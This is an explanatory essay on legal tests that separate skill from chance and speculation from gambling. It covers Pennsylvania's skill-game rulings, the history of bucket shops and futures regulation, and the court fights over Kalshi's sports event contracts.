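This reasoning has some merit, since chess doesn't become a game of chance when two beginners play it badly, and a bar owner needs to know whether a machine is legal before buying it. But beginners at chess still decide the result with their own moves, whereas the reels alone determine the result for a customer who never touches the Follow Me prompt. The 1983 decision also required courts to weigh the skill and chance "present in the play of each machine", which suggests looking at how people play. Records of 415 million hands were available in the New York poker trial, but nobody had comparable records for these machines.

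The Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a nearly hidden skill game could make a slot machine legal. The majority did not have to answer that question because the legislature had made it irrelevant in 2017.

### Every mixture of skill and chance

Since 2004, Pennsylvania's Gaming Act has allowed slot machines in licensed casinos. Act 42 of 2017 amended its definition of a slot machine to include two new kinds. In a "skill slot machine", the player's skill is "the predominant factor in affecting the outcome of the game". In a "hybrid slot machine", skill and chance both affect the outcome. Along with ordinary slot machines, these cover every mixture of skill and chance, so a machine's mixture no longer affects whether it meets the definition. If lawmakers had only moved the line between skill and chance, designers would have aimed for the new line.

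Wecht thought the definition had arguably worked this way from the start, because the 2004 text already covered machines that pay out through skill, chance or both. He thought the new terms could only refer to the predominant factor test, which courts had just used to declare the machines legal.

Police in Philadelphia seized machines in 2017 and 2018, and Pace-O-Matic sued to have them declared legal. The company could no longer keep its machines out of the definition by arguing that they involved skill, so it argued that the Gaming Act didn't apply to them at all. It had a strong financial reason to do so, since a license for a large casino costs $50 million at the outset and casinos also pay heavy taxes on slot machine revenue.

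In 2019 Commonwealth Court ruled for Pace-O-Matic in *POM v. Department of Revenue*. The judges agreed that the machine fitted the definition of a slot machine, but they held that the Act regulates only licensed slot machines in licensed places, since it provides licenses for casinos, racetracks and resort hotels and none for taverns. They also relied on a statement by the 2017 bill's main sponsor, who was asked in the House whether the bill would outlaw the skill games already in truck stops and social clubs and replied, "I do not believe so".

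The remaining question was whether the machine violated the Crimes Code. In the 2023 case about the sports bar, the same court used a dictionary definition of a slot machine and decided that the memory game distinguished Pace-O-Matic's machine from one. The machine was therefore a slot machine under the other law but not under the Crimes Code, and it violated neither.

### Why the Supreme Court disagreed

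Wecht started from a subsection of the Crimes Code that Commonwealth Court had overlooked in both cases. The subsection exempts gambling that is "lawfully conducted" under the Gaming Act, and the Gaming Act repeals the Crimes Code's ban only where the two conflict. Wecht concluded that the two laws form one scheme and that "slot machine" has the same meaning in both. Operating a slot machine that the Gaming Act doesn't permit is still a crime.

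Wecht also found no support in the text for the idea that the Gaming Act binds only people with licenses. By that logic, he wrote, someone could run a casino's slot machines in a backyard and be free of the Act as long as he never applied for a license. One section provides that "no person" may manufacture slot machines for use in Pennsylvania without a license. Another applies to any "licensed entity or other person". Commonwealth Court had read that section as restricting only what happens inside licensed facilities. Wecht replied that, on this reading, the legislature would have made a special effort to stop people from building a slot machine factory on a casino floor. As for the sponsor's remark, another legislator had said in the same debate that he believed the bill would outlaw all games of skill.

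Pace-O-Matic's best argument was about grammar. The Act's list of things that can be slot machines ends with "machine or other device approved by the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board", and the company said its product couldn't be a slot machine because the Board had never approved it. The phrase is ambiguous, since "approved" could apply to everything in the list or only to "other device". Similarly, if a park admits "bicycles, scooters or other vehicles approved by the warden", it isn't obvious whether a bicycle needs approval.

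Wecht called the company's reading plausible but preferred to attach "approved" only to "other device", partly because no comma separates them. He put more weight on the consequences of the company's reading. If a machine counted as a slot machine only with the Board's approval, the ban on unlicensed manufacture would forbid making Board-approved machines without the Board's approval, and it is hard to see how anybody could break it. Anyone could also escape the Act by not seeking approval, so compliance with the casino rules would be voluntary.

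This is a strong argument about what the legislature wanted, but it is less convincing against a bar owner facing prosecution. Commonwealth Court had noted that judges should resolve doubts about criminal laws in favor of the accused. Wecht conceded that the definition was "at least arguably ambiguous", yet he concluded that the statutes were unambiguous and did not separately address the court's point.

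### The other justices, and Skee-Ball

All six justices who took part agreed that the Dauphin County machines were illegal, but three had reservations about the reasoning or the remedy.

Justice Christine Donohue would have kept the predominant factor test. Police may seize only a "gambling device", and Donohue thought a slot machine counts as one only if people use it for gambling, which the test determines. If the legislature had wanted to abolish the test, she argued, it would have amended the Crimes Code. Wecht answered that changing the definition of a slot machine had the same effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Donohue still found, under the test, that chance predominates in the machine. The majority didn't dispute how she applied the test, so Follow Me might have failed even without Act 42.

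Justice Kevin Brobson, joined by Justice Sallie Mundy, dissented from part of the ruling in Pace-O-Matic's own lawsuit. The Department of Revenue had asked for an order stopping the company from selling machines until it had the proper licenses. Brobson pointed out that no such license is available to a company that puts slot machines in unlicensed places. Wecht replied that this only confirmed the business was illegal.

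Pace-O-Matic and the bar also warned that the Gaming Act's definition could cover arcade games. The definition includes machines that pay out "merchandise or anything of value whatsoever", whether players win by skill or chance. That seems to describe Skee-Ball, an arcade game in which players roll balls up a ramp to win tickets that they exchange for toys. The state's lawyers called this argument the "Chuck E. Cheese defense", after a chain of children's restaurants with arcades.

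Wecht acknowledged that the warning was correct as a reading of the text. In 1993 the court had protected similar machines in a pizza shop because the prizes were always worth less than the cost of playing, but the Gaming Act's definition has no such limit. If the legislature's words did cover Skee-Ball, he wrote, "then so be it", and courts could deal with any raids on children's arcades when they happened. He added that lawmakers could write an exception, as other states have. Alabama exempts some machines that award toys and other noncash prizes, and Texas has a "fuzzy animal exception".

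The 2017 definition is over-inclusive because it ignores skill. Without skill as a factor, an arcade game differs from a slot machine mainly in the size and kind of its prizes. An exception for small prizes would draw a new line, and a manufacturer could then design machines to fall on the exempt side.

### After the stay

The owners had reason to feel misled. In 2025 the same court had stopped the Gaming Control Board from rejecting license applicants as unfit only because they had worked with skill machines. Courts, manufacturers and their lawyers had all told these people that the business was legal. For the same reason, Wecht suspended the 2026 ruling for 120 days, until October 13, which kept police from acting on it and gave the legislature time to change the law.

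Many lawmakers wanted to legalize the machines and tax them, but they couldn't agree on a rate. According to Caruso, Meyer and White in *Skill games are slot machines, must adhere to Pa.'s gambling law*, the governor proposed 52 percent of revenue, Senate Republican leaders 35 percent and other Republicans 16 percent. The state taxes casino slot machines at 55 percent. Casinos wanted a high rate on skill games, and the skill game industry said a high rate would put it out of business. The state's fiscal office estimated that a tax could eventually raise more than a billion dollars a year.

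The last scheduled voting day passed without a law. Some lawmakers and industry groups then asked the court to extend the deadline to February 10, according to WPXI's *Petition seeks to extend Pennsylvania's skill games stay through Feb. 10* (2026). The court refused in two one-page orders, according to The Express' *Supreme Court denies request to extend deadline for skill games* (2026).

From October 14, only licensed casinos and certain licensed truck stops could operate skill machines. Pace-O-Matic planned to switch its machines off and leave them in place. Tupikova (2026) reported in *Pennsylvania Police Say Switched-Off Skill Games Can Still Be Seized* that the State Police had announced they could seize switched-off machines too.

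Most owners gave up their machines quickly. Police visited 12,202 venues over the next four weeks and found skill games at only 68, according to Tupikova's *Pennsylvania Skill Games Gone From Almost Every Venue, Police Say* (2026). Officers may have missed machines in back rooms, but the change is still large. The hosts lost income, since businesses with Pace-O-Matic machines had kept about 40 percent of the profit. Cuffe's *Skill games removal leaves Philly stores struggling, experts split* (2026) described Philadelphia shop owners worried about lost income, while others worried about gambling.

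The police also warned that cashless sweepstakes machines are still illegal. Adding more skill can no longer help a manufacturer in Pennsylvania, so these machines are presumably an attempt to remove another element of gambling, either the payment or the prize.

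## Futures, bucket shops and the economic purpose test

Pennsylvania ended up regulating who may run a gaming machine and where, regardless of how much skill or chance is involved. American law on grain trading had taken a similar route a century earlier, after judges tried to distinguish trade from betting by asking what the traders intended.

A futures contract is a standardized promise to buy or sell a fixed quantity of something at a set price on a later date. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling, 2003) gives the example of a contract for 5,000 bushels of corn at $2.20 a bushel. The corn is worth $11,000, but the buyer puts down a deposit, or margin, of only about $500.

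Suppose a farmer sells one of these contracts in the spring, and a speculator who expects corn prices to rise buys it. At harvest the farmer sells 5,000 bushels at the market price, and the two sides settle the contract in cash.

| Price at harvest | Farmer's corn sells for | Farmer's gain on the contract | Farmer's total | Speculator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | $9,500 | $1,500 | $11,000 | −$1,500 |
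| $2.20 | $11,000 | $0 | $11,000 | $0 |
| $2.50 | $12,500 | −$1,500 | $11,000 | $1,500 |

The farmer is hedging and gets $11,000 whatever happens to the price. The speculator takes over the risk in the hope of a profit, and a drop of 10 cents a bushel would wipe out the $500 deposit. Farmers need speculators because there may not be enough millers who want to lock in a price on the same day.

Either side could get out early by making the opposite trade. Someone who has bought 5,000 bushels and then sells 5,000 for the same month owes nothing except any difference between the two prices. According to Jickling, traders settled only about 0.7 percent of US futures contracts by delivering the goods.

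Bucket shops, which appeared in the 1870s, offered the same payoff without sending orders to the exchange. Each shop displayed exchange prices that came in by telegraph and took the other side of its customers' bets. At the prices above, a customer could put down $500, "buy" 5,000 bushels at $2.20 and collect a $500 profit when the quoted price reached $2.30.

Even the farmer could have hedged at a bucket shop and got the same results as in the table, provided the shop paid. But the shop lost money whenever its customers won, so it had a reason not to pay. Its customers also had no effect on the price of corn, which buyers and sellers set on the exchange.

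### Intent to deliver

Judges could not tell futures contracts from bets on prices by their payoffs, so they asked what the parties intended. Lawyers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co* (1905) summarized the precedents as holding that a contract was an unenforceable wager if the parties meant to settle it only by paying the difference in price. The written form didn't matter, and judges inferred intent from almost any surrounding circumstances.

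Intent is hard to prove, and the intent test gave losing traders a reason to claim, even falsely, that they had only been gambling. In *White v. Barber* (1887), the trader White tried to recover money that Barber had paid out to settle wheat sales on the Chicago Board of Trade. White claimed that the sales were wagers because neither man had intended any delivery. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because his own conduct contradicted the claim and Barber had not understood the sales as wagers.

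### Holmes on offsetting trades

Illinois wrote the test into a statute in 1887, banning places that allowed "pretended buying and selling" of grain by people who did not intend to deliver or pay for it. The Christie Grain and Stock Company then tried to use this law against the Board of Trade.

The Board collected the prices in its trading pits and distributed them through telegraph companies, which promised not to supply bucket shops. Christie published the prices without permission, and the Board sued. Christie's main defense was that the Board itself ran the greatest bucket shop, so its prices deserved no legal protection. No grain changed hands in at least three quarters of the trades in the grain pit, and Christie's lawyers put the figure at 95 percent.

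Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, explained why grain was rarely delivered. Suppose trader A sells 5,000 bushels of May wheat to B, B sells the same amount to C, C to D, and D to A. If everyone delivered, the wheat would end up back with A. The members' clerks compared their books to find such rings and canceled the deliveries, leaving only price differences to pay. If the four sales were at 90, 91, 93 and 92 cents a bushel, A would pay $100 and D $50, while B would receive $50 and C $100.

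Holmes wrote that "a set-off is in legal effect a delivery." Traders could expect to settle this way and still intend their contracts to bind them. He pointed out that many of them were hedging, a serious business purpose. He placed purchases "on different ground" if the parties understood that they would only pay the difference in price. He also defended speculation by competent people as "the self-adjustment of society to the probable", but conceded that incompetent imitators ruin themselves.

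Holmes had replaced the question of what traders expected with the question of what their contracts obliged them to do. Obligations are easier to prove than expectations, but the test is also easier to satisfy, since an exchange can require delivery in a contract that almost nobody will settle that way. Few players used Pace-O-Matic's memory game either, but the delivery clause affects even traders who never use it. If corn sells for $2.20 a bushel at the delivery point while an expiring future stands at $2.30, a trader can buy corn, sell the future and deliver, making $500 before costs on a 5,000-bushel contract. Such trades push the two prices together, so the futures price follows the price of real corn.

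The ruling covered only trades between members of the exchange, and Holmes declined to discuss the customers for whom they traded. He also held that the Board would have won even if its members had been gambling, because "the statistics of crime are property" like any other statistics. Three justices dissented.

The ruling let the exchange cut bucket shops off from the prices they needed. According to the magazine Financial History (2018), the shops had faded away by 1915.

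### Licensed exchanges

Congress first tried to outlaw bucket shops in 1921, but the Supreme Court struck down that law. The Grain Futures Act of 1922 put grain exchanges under federal supervision. The Court upheld it in *Board of Trade v. Olsen* (1923), accepting Congress's finding that speculation and manipulation on the exchanges affected the price of actual grain. In 1974 Congress overhauled the law, by then called the Commodity Exchange Act, and created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to enforce it.

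Under this law, people may trade futures only on a licensed exchange, unless an exemption applies. Any other futures contract is illegal and unenforceable. Nobody has to find out what a trader intended, because the same rule applies to a dentist betting on corn and a farmer hedging.

The dispute then moved to what counts as a futures contract, which the Act doesn't define. FindLaw's *Credit Derivatives* lists the features that courts and the CFTC looked for, including standard terms, participation by the general public, and the ability to close a position by offset. Offsetting, which Holmes had accepted as a form of delivery, was now a sign that a contract had to trade on an exchange.

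The licensing rule determined where people could trade futures, but not which futures an exchange could offer. An exchange might have listed contracts useful only for betting.

### The economic purpose test

Omarova's *License to deal* traces the test to a bill the House of Representatives passed in 1974. The bill would have required each new futures contract to serve businesses, either by helping them hedge or by revealing prices. Exchanges objected that nobody could predict how people would use a new product. The Senate preferred vaguer wording, and the final law required an exchange to show that trading in the contract "will not be contrary to the public interest". But the report accompanying the compromise explained that this wording included the idea of an economic purpose test.

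The CFTC responded in 1975 by issuing Guideline No. 1. An exchange had to show that its contract was "reasonably expected to serve, on more than occasional basis," as a tool for hedging or price discovery by commercial users of the commodity. The contract also had to pass a broader public interest test.

The CFTC's *Economic and Public Interest Requirements for Contract Market Designation* (1999) contains the guideline's last version, which shows what evidence an exchange had to supply. For a contract that required delivery, the application included:

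- a description of the market for the actual commodity;
- a chart of 15 contract terms, from the grade of the goods to the delivery months, explaining how each matched ordinary trade practice or why it differed;
- an estimate of how much of the commodity would be available for delivery in the months with the lowest supply;
- a cap on each speculator's position in the delivery month, set at no more than a quarter of that supply.

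The last two items guard against a corner, in which a trader buys more corn for delivery than sellers can find and can then set the price. If only 20 million bushels were available, no speculator could hold contracts for more than 5 million bushels, the equivalent of 1,000 standard contracts.

An exchange that settled its contract in cash had to show that the settlement price was reliable and hard to manipulate. If it got the price by polling dealers, it had to ask at least eight of them, or four if none traded for their own account.

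The exchange had to supply evidence of expected hedging or pricing only if the CFTC asked. In 1992 the CFTC had dropped the requirement for a separate justification, reasoning that a contract's economic purpose was "often implicit" in the rest of the application. Officials mostly checked the contract's design, which was a proxy for its likely use.

### More than an occasional basis

The guideline gave no percentage for "more than an occasional basis", but the phrase plainly sets a lower threshold than the predominant factor test in gambling law. A contract could pass even if speculators made most of the trades, as long as some businesses could be expected to use it regularly. A higher threshold would have been self-defeating, because hedgers need speculators to trade with.

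The 1999 text refers to hedging "and/or price basing", so a contract could qualify even without hedgers. Price basing means using the futures price to set the price of a real sale. For example, a grain buyer might offer farmers ten cents a bushel less than the December futures price, and neither side needs to trade futures.

The test also depended on a forecast, because an exchange had to apply before anyone had traded the contract, whereas the judge in the poker trial could look at records of actual play.

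Exchanges won approval for an increasing variety of contracts. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) lists approvals for futures on mortgage-backed securities in 1975, a stock index in 1982, consumer prices in 1985, catastrophe insurance in 1992 and temperatures in Atlanta in 1999. Nobody can deliver a stock index or a temperature in any ordinary sense. By the 1980s, federal law required stock index futures to settle in cash, which had once marked a contract as a wager.

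The Atlanta contract shows how broadly hedging could be interpreted. Nobody can buy or sell temperature itself, but a gas company earns less in a warm winter and might want to insure against that loss. By the same reasoning, a contract on almost any event that regularly costs some business money could pass the economic purpose test.

The CFTC concluded in 2026 that the test had been of little use, because no contract had ever been prohibited for lacking an economic purpose. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Omarova quotes a leading treatise that gave contracts without a commercial purpose "long odds" of approval, so exchanges had good reason not to submit them. The CFTC was also arguing for a new rule without the test. Still, without a single rejection, it is hard to know which contracts would have failed.

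### Swaps

Banks and securities firms avoided the exchanges by offering private contracts that served the same purpose as futures. Suppose a company owes $10 million at an interest rate that changes with the market. In an interest rate swap, it agrees to pay a dealer a fixed 6 percent a year on $10 million, and the dealer agrees to pay it the market rate on the same amount. If the market rate rises to 8 percent, the company pays its lender $800,000 a year, receives $800,000 from the dealer and pays the dealer $600,000. Its net cost is $600,000 a year at any market rate.

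The company could get much the same protection from interest rate futures. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in 1997 that swaps resembled futures in their economic function but were privately negotiated. The resemblance created a legal risk, because if a court decided that a swap was really a future, the contract would be illegal and the losing side could refuse to pay. White had tried a similar argument a century earlier.

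The CFTC issued a policy statement in 1989 to reassure swap dealers, then adopted a formal exemption in 1993 with four conditions. Only large or wealthy parties could take part, they had to negotiate the terms individually, each side's ability to pay had to matter to the deal, and nobody could set up an exchange for swaps.

By 2000, Jickling wrote, the market for financial swaps met only the first condition. Dealers had standardized many of their contracts, and companies had introduced or proposed exchanges and clearing houses for swaps. A clearing house guarantees payment if the buyer or seller defaults, so traders no longer need to care who is on the other side. Clearing made swaps safer but also made them look more like futures. The conditions that kept swaps out of the legal category of futures therefore discouraged a useful safety measure.

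### Hybrid instruments

Hybrid instruments are securities that contain a derivative. For example, a company might sell a $1,000 bond that repays the principal plus $10 for every dollar by which the price of oil exceeds $20 a barrel. The buyer gets an ordinary bond and an option on oil. If the law treated the whole product as a commodity derivative, the company might have to sell it through a futures exchange, which is poorly suited to borrowing money.

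Treatment under the CFTC's 1993 rules on hybrids depended on the relative values of the two parts when the company issued the security. Roughly, a bond worth $900 with an option worth $100 was not regulated as a derivative, because the bond was worth more. This is a predominance test, like the one for skill and chance, but it is easier to apply because traders can price bonds and options separately. It was also easy to pass. An issuer whose option was too valuable could make the bond larger, and a buyer who wanted a bigger bet on oil could buy ten of the securities.

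Congress wrote its own predominance test for hybrids in 2000. A hybrid counts as predominantly a security if the buyer pays the full price at the start, never owes anything more, and doesn't receive margin payments from the issuer as prices move, and if no one markets it as a futures contract. These conditions protect buyers from losing more than they paid, which can happen with futures. But the test doesn't compare the hybrid's two parts, so a bond can meet it even if its entire repayment depends on the price of oil, or if it pays three times any increase in that price.

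### Why Congress dropped prior approval

Exchanges had opposed the economic purpose test from the start. In 1976 an advisory committee to the CFTC took a similar view. It argued that people use futures prices to decide what to produce and store, so any actively traded contract would probably benefit the economy unless it had some flaw. People would generally not trade a useless contract. The head of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange told Congress in 1982 that the marketplace should decide which contracts were useful.

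The exchanges' stronger argument in the 1990s was competition. Swap dealers could offer a new product at once, while the CFTC could take up to a year to approve a new futures contract. Foreign exchanges were also entering the American market. In 1997 the CFTC set up a fast track that approved some contracts in as few as ten days, but the exchanges wanted the approval requirement abolished. By June 1999 the face value of outstanding off-exchange derivatives was $81.4 trillion. This overstates the money at stake, since the two sides of an interest rate swap never exchange the principal, but the market was growing much faster than the exchanges.

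Weisbach's advice from tax law, to treat close substitutes alike, would have supported either regulating swaps more or regulating futures less. Congress loosened the rules for both. In 1999 the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the main financial regulators recommended excluding many swaps between large parties from the Commodity Exchange Act, and in December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act did so. It also repealed the public interest requirement for new futures, which ended the economic purpose test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC later revived a form of the test and then proposed to abandon it.

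Since then, an exchange has been able to certify that a contract complies with the law and list it the next business day. It can still list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, and ordinary investors still have to trade futures on a licensed exchange.

The main argument against the repeal is that it removed a check on contracts that serve only speculation. Posner and Weyl (2012) blamed the 2008 financial crisis partly on speculation in complex derivatives. In *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, they proposed a stricter version of prior approval, in which firms would need a government agency's permission before selling any new financial product, much as drug companies do for new drugs. They based this on the insurable interest doctrine, under which people may insure only things whose loss would hurt them.

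Cochrane (2012), in *FDA for financial innovation*, replied that speculators provide price discovery and liquid markets for everyone else. Posner and Weyl partly agreed, acknowledging that someone who buys Facebook shares is betting on its earnings and that such bets help steer money toward good companies. But the benefit depends on where people speculate. Bucket shop customers' orders never reached the exchange, so their speculation did nothing to make grain prices more accurate.

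The economic purpose test would probably not have prevented the 2008 crisis. The CFTC had never applied it to swaps, and many of the derivatives involved would probably have passed it, because lenders could use them more than occasionally to hedge their loans. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, which ended the test, also left swaps between large parties mostly unregulated, and that probably mattered more. In 2010 Congress reversed much of that decision by moving many swaps onto regulated trading platforms and through clearing houses, but it did not restore prior approval for futures.

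## Sports event contracts: swaps or bets

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which moved many swaps onto regulated platforms, defines a swap very broadly. Companies now rely on that definition to offer something very like sports betting across the United States, including in states that prohibit sports betting. The largest of these companies is Kalshi, which runs an exchange under a CFTC license. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether its sports contracts are swaps or bets.

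### The same wager on an exchange and at a sportsbook

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a football fan expects the Las Vegas Raiders to win by more than 7.5 points on Sunday. On Kalshi, the fan can buy "Yes" contracts that each pay $1 if this happens and nothing otherwise. At 40 cents each, 100 contracts cost $40. A Nevada sportsbook might take $40 on the same result at odds of 3 to 2.

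| Result | 100 contracts at 40 cents | $40 bet at 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raiders win by 8 or more | Gain $60 | Gain $60 |
| Anything else | Lose $40 | Lose $40 |

The payoffs match, apart from fees, but on an exchange the other side of the wager is another trader, who pays 60 cents for a "No" contract. The two traders' payments add up to the dollar that one of them will collect, and the exchange earns a fee whoever wins.

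A sportsbook sets the odds and pays the winners itself, so, like a bucket shop, it makes more money when its customers lose. If the Raiders have a 40 percent chance of winning, the sportsbook will offer odds a little below 3 to 2. At 7 to 5, a winning $40 bet earns $56, so the sportsbook makes an average of 0.6 × $40 − 0.4 × $56 = $1.60 per bet.

An exchange also lets people sell early. If the Raiders lead by 14 points at halftime and the price rises to 75 cents, the fan can sell for $75 and keep a $35 profit. The price also serves as a forecast. According to the Congressional Research Service, people commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60 percent chance. The CFTC considers such forecasts a public benefit and cites Federal Reserve research on Kalshi's markets. But that research concerned economic forecasts, and it is less clear who benefits from a better estimate of the Raiders' winning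 margin.

### The swap definition and the special rule

Under the 2010 definition, swaps include any contract whose payment depends on whether, or to what extent, "an event or contingency associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence" occurs. The CFTC has "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps on licensed exchanges, and Kalshi argues that state gambling laws therefore don't apply to its contracts. The law also forbids ordinary people to trade swaps off those exchanges. So if the Raiders contract is a swap, the sportsbook's version appears to be an illegal swap.

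Congress also added a "special rule" for event contracts. The CFTC "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, "gaming", activity that is illegal under state or federal law, or something similar. Exchanges can't list a contract once the CFTC has made that finding.

The CFTC went further in 2011 with Rule 40.11, which provided that an exchange "shall not list" contracts involving these activities, whether or not the CFTC had examined them. The agency didn't define gaming, a term it called "not susceptible to easy definition". Enforcement was also weak, because exchanges could still certify their own contracts as lawful.

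### What it means to "involve" gaming

The CFTC first used the special rule to block election contracts, from the exchange Nadex in 2012 and from Kalshi in 2023. Kalshi's contracts were on which party would control each house of Congress. Although Rule 40.11 already banned gaming contracts outright, in both cases the agency also examined whether the contracts were against the public interest, using a form of the old economic purpose test. It found that Kalshi's contracts were not useful for hedging or for setting prices, and that they could undermine the integrity of elections.

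The agency had to explain how the contracts involved gaming, since an election is not a game. It reasoned that buying a contract means staking money on an uncertain result, which is gaming. It also found that the contracts involved unlawful activity, because many states prohibit betting on elections.

Kalshi sued, and in 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that the CFTC had misread the word "involve". The court held that the question is whether the underlying event relates to gaming, regardless of what buyers are doing when they trade. These readings classify contracts very differently:

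| Contract pays on | Does the event relate to gaming? | Is buying the contract gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the Senate | No | Yes |
| Temperature in Atlanta | No | Yes, by the same logic |
| A football game | Yes | Yes |

The CFTC read "gaming" too broadly. Every event contract stakes money on an uncertain result, so gaming would have covered all the other categories. The court's reading avoids this problem, but it makes sports contracts the clearest example of gaming.

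While defending its election contracts, Kalshi told the appeals court that the "classic example" of a gaming contract was one on a sporting event, and that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets." It began listing sports contracts in January 2025.

By then the CFTC was becoming less willing to object. In 2020 it opened a review of contracts on professional football games, and the exchange withdrew them after staff drafted an order against them. In January 2025 it opened a review of two sports contracts from a different exchange. That exchange refused to suspend trading, and the CFTC, whose leadership changed after the 2024 election, let the contracts stand. The agency also dropped its appeal in the election case and never reviewed Kalshi's sports contracts.

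### How fast the market grew

Licensed exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021, and about 1,600 in 2025. Trading on these markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025. In November 2026 alone, consumers traded $30.8 billion, according to a Macquarie analyst quoted by Sieroty (2026) in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*. Kalshi had 65 percent of the market.

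Sports contracts accounted for $18.8 billion of the November total, slightly more than the $18.1 billion that Americans bet with online sportsbooks. The comparison is rough because traders can buy and resell a contract several times during a game, and each sale adds to the volume. Sports made up 58 percent of trading on Kalshi, down from 91 percent at the start of the year.

A firm that moves its betting business onto an exchange can reach customers in every state without state gambling licenses. Kalshi advertised "legal sports betting in all 50 states." Established betting companies have followed. DraftKings, which lobbied New York to classify its fantasy contests as games of skill, took in $872 million on its own prediction market in November.

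### Why the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi

New Jersey and Nevada both told Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts, and it sued both. Nevada's regulator had warned that it might bring civil or criminal proceedings. Trial courts in both states issued preliminary injunctions, temporary orders that protected Kalshi while the cases went on.

On April 6, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the New Jersey injunction by two votes to one, becoming the first federal appeals court to hold that federal law displaces state gambling law for these contracts (ElHachem, *Where The Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands*, 2026). In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Mary Jo Flaherty* (2026), Judge David Porter read the definition of a swap literally and reasoned that a contract that pays on a sports result is a swap because the result can have financial consequences.

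Porter then asked what New Jersey was trying to regulate. As Bloomberg Government reported in *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win*, the state said it was regulating sports gambling, which states have long controlled. Porter thought the statute's text favored a narrower description, trading on licensed exchanges. Congress had created the CFTC partly to replace a patchwork of state rules on futures trading, and a national exchange would be hard to run if each state could ban some of its contracts.

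Judge Jane Roth dissented. According to Morvillo Abramowitz's *A Swap By Any Other Name*, she pointed out that even a bet on a "friendly neighborhood ping pong match" has a potential financial consequence, because the winner gets money. On the majority's reading, friends who made that bet would be trading an illegal swap and committing a felony. The majority answered that the CFTC could use its regulations to exclude such bets from the definition of a swap.

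### Event or outcome

On August 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada in *Kalshiex, LLC v. Assad* (2026). Its three judges agreed with the Third Circuit that states can't regulate swaps on licensed exchanges. The case depended on whether the sports contracts were swaps, and Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for the court that they probably weren't.

The trial judge in Nevada had first protected Kalshi and then changed his mind, partly because of the word "event". He reasoned that the Super Bowl is an event, so a contract on whether it takes place could be a swap, but a particular team's victory is the outcome of that event. Nelson agreed that people don't ordinarily call a team's victory an event, and he noted that dictionaries mark "outcome" as an archaic or rare sense of "event". He also thought that "event" and "occurrence" should have different meanings, since Congress used both in the same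 sentence.

This distinction is weaker than the rest of the opinion. The definition also covers a "contingency", and a Raiders win by eight points seems to be one, but the judges said little about that word. A contract designer could also easily get around the distinction. One of the two contracts the CFTC reviewed in 2025 paid out according to which city would host a championship team's celebration. A victory parade is an event in the ordinary sense, and it happens only if the team wins.

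### Hedging or creating risk

Nelson also compared sports contracts with the other items in the swap definition, such as agreements on interest rates, currencies and commodity prices. Those contracts let businesses pass on risks they already have. He accepted Nevada's argument that Kalshi's contracts instead "create risk, largely for ordinary consumers, where none previously existed".

Kalshi replied that sports results affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local businesses, which is true of some results. Suppose a bar near the stadium expects to earn an extra $10,000 if its team reaches the playoffs. The bar buys 10,000 "No" contracts on the team reaching them, at 60 cents each, for $6,000. If the team gets in, the bar earns its extra $10,000 and loses the $6,000. If the team misses, the contracts pay $10,000. The bar ends up $4,000 ahead either way, so it has hedged as effectively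 as a farmer who sells corn futures.

It is much harder to find a business that needs protection against the Raiders winning by seven points rather than eight, except perhaps a bookmaker with too many bets on one side. The economic purpose test could have separated these two contracts based on whether businesses would use them for hedging more than occasionally. But Congress repealed that test in 2000, and the 2010 definition requires only an association with a *potential* consequence, not any hedging use.

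Nelson handled this by reading "associated with" narrowly. The event must have an inherent connection to a financial consequence, and downstream effects don't count. Judge Kenneth Lee, who agreed in a separate opinion, thought it fanciful that Congress meant to include consequences such as New York Mets fans drinking more beer after a loss. He left open that "some unique sports events" might qualify, which could help the bar owner more than the football fan.

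But the word "inherent" comes from Nelson and the trial judge, not the statute. It also fits awkwardly with weather swaps, which the statutory definition lists by name. Cold weather matters financially because it affects heating bills and crops, which are also downstream consequences. Nelson replied only that weather is unlike the winner of a game.

### Where would the definition stop?

The Ninth Circuit's strongest reason was that Kalshi's reading has no limit. Kalshi argued that practically everything has a potential economic consequence. If so, requiring one excludes almost nothing, and every bet at a Las Vegas sportsbook is an unlawful swap. Nelson doubted that Congress had meant to outlaw the sports betting industry, or to move it under a federal financial regulator, in a law about Wall Street. Nobody had suggested that Congress meant to do either until more than a decade after the law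 passed.

The Third Circuit's answer is that the CFTC can exclude bets it doesn't want to regulate, which has some precedent. Life insurance fits the literal definition of a swap because it pays on an event with an obvious financial consequence, yet in 2012 the CFTC explained that it wouldn't treat traditional insurance as swaps. So officials had known for years that the literal definition was too wide. But relying on later exclusions implies that Congress did cover bets on neighborhood ping-pong. Nelson noted that this example was less far-fetched than the Third Circuit supposed, because Kalshi offers contracts on table tennis.

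Nelson also dismissed the differences in market structure as "distinctions without differences", because the swap definition doesn't depend on whether the seller sets the odds. He added that a Kalshi affiliate, Kalshi Trading, buys and sells on the exchange, so some customers are betting against Kalshi's own group.

### Kalshi's best argument

Kalshi's best argument rests on the special rule, which lets the CFTC block event contracts that involve gaming. Congress would hardly have granted that power if such contracts were always outside the CFTC's control. The words "may determine" also imply that the agency can let some of them trade. Lee admitted that this gave him pause.

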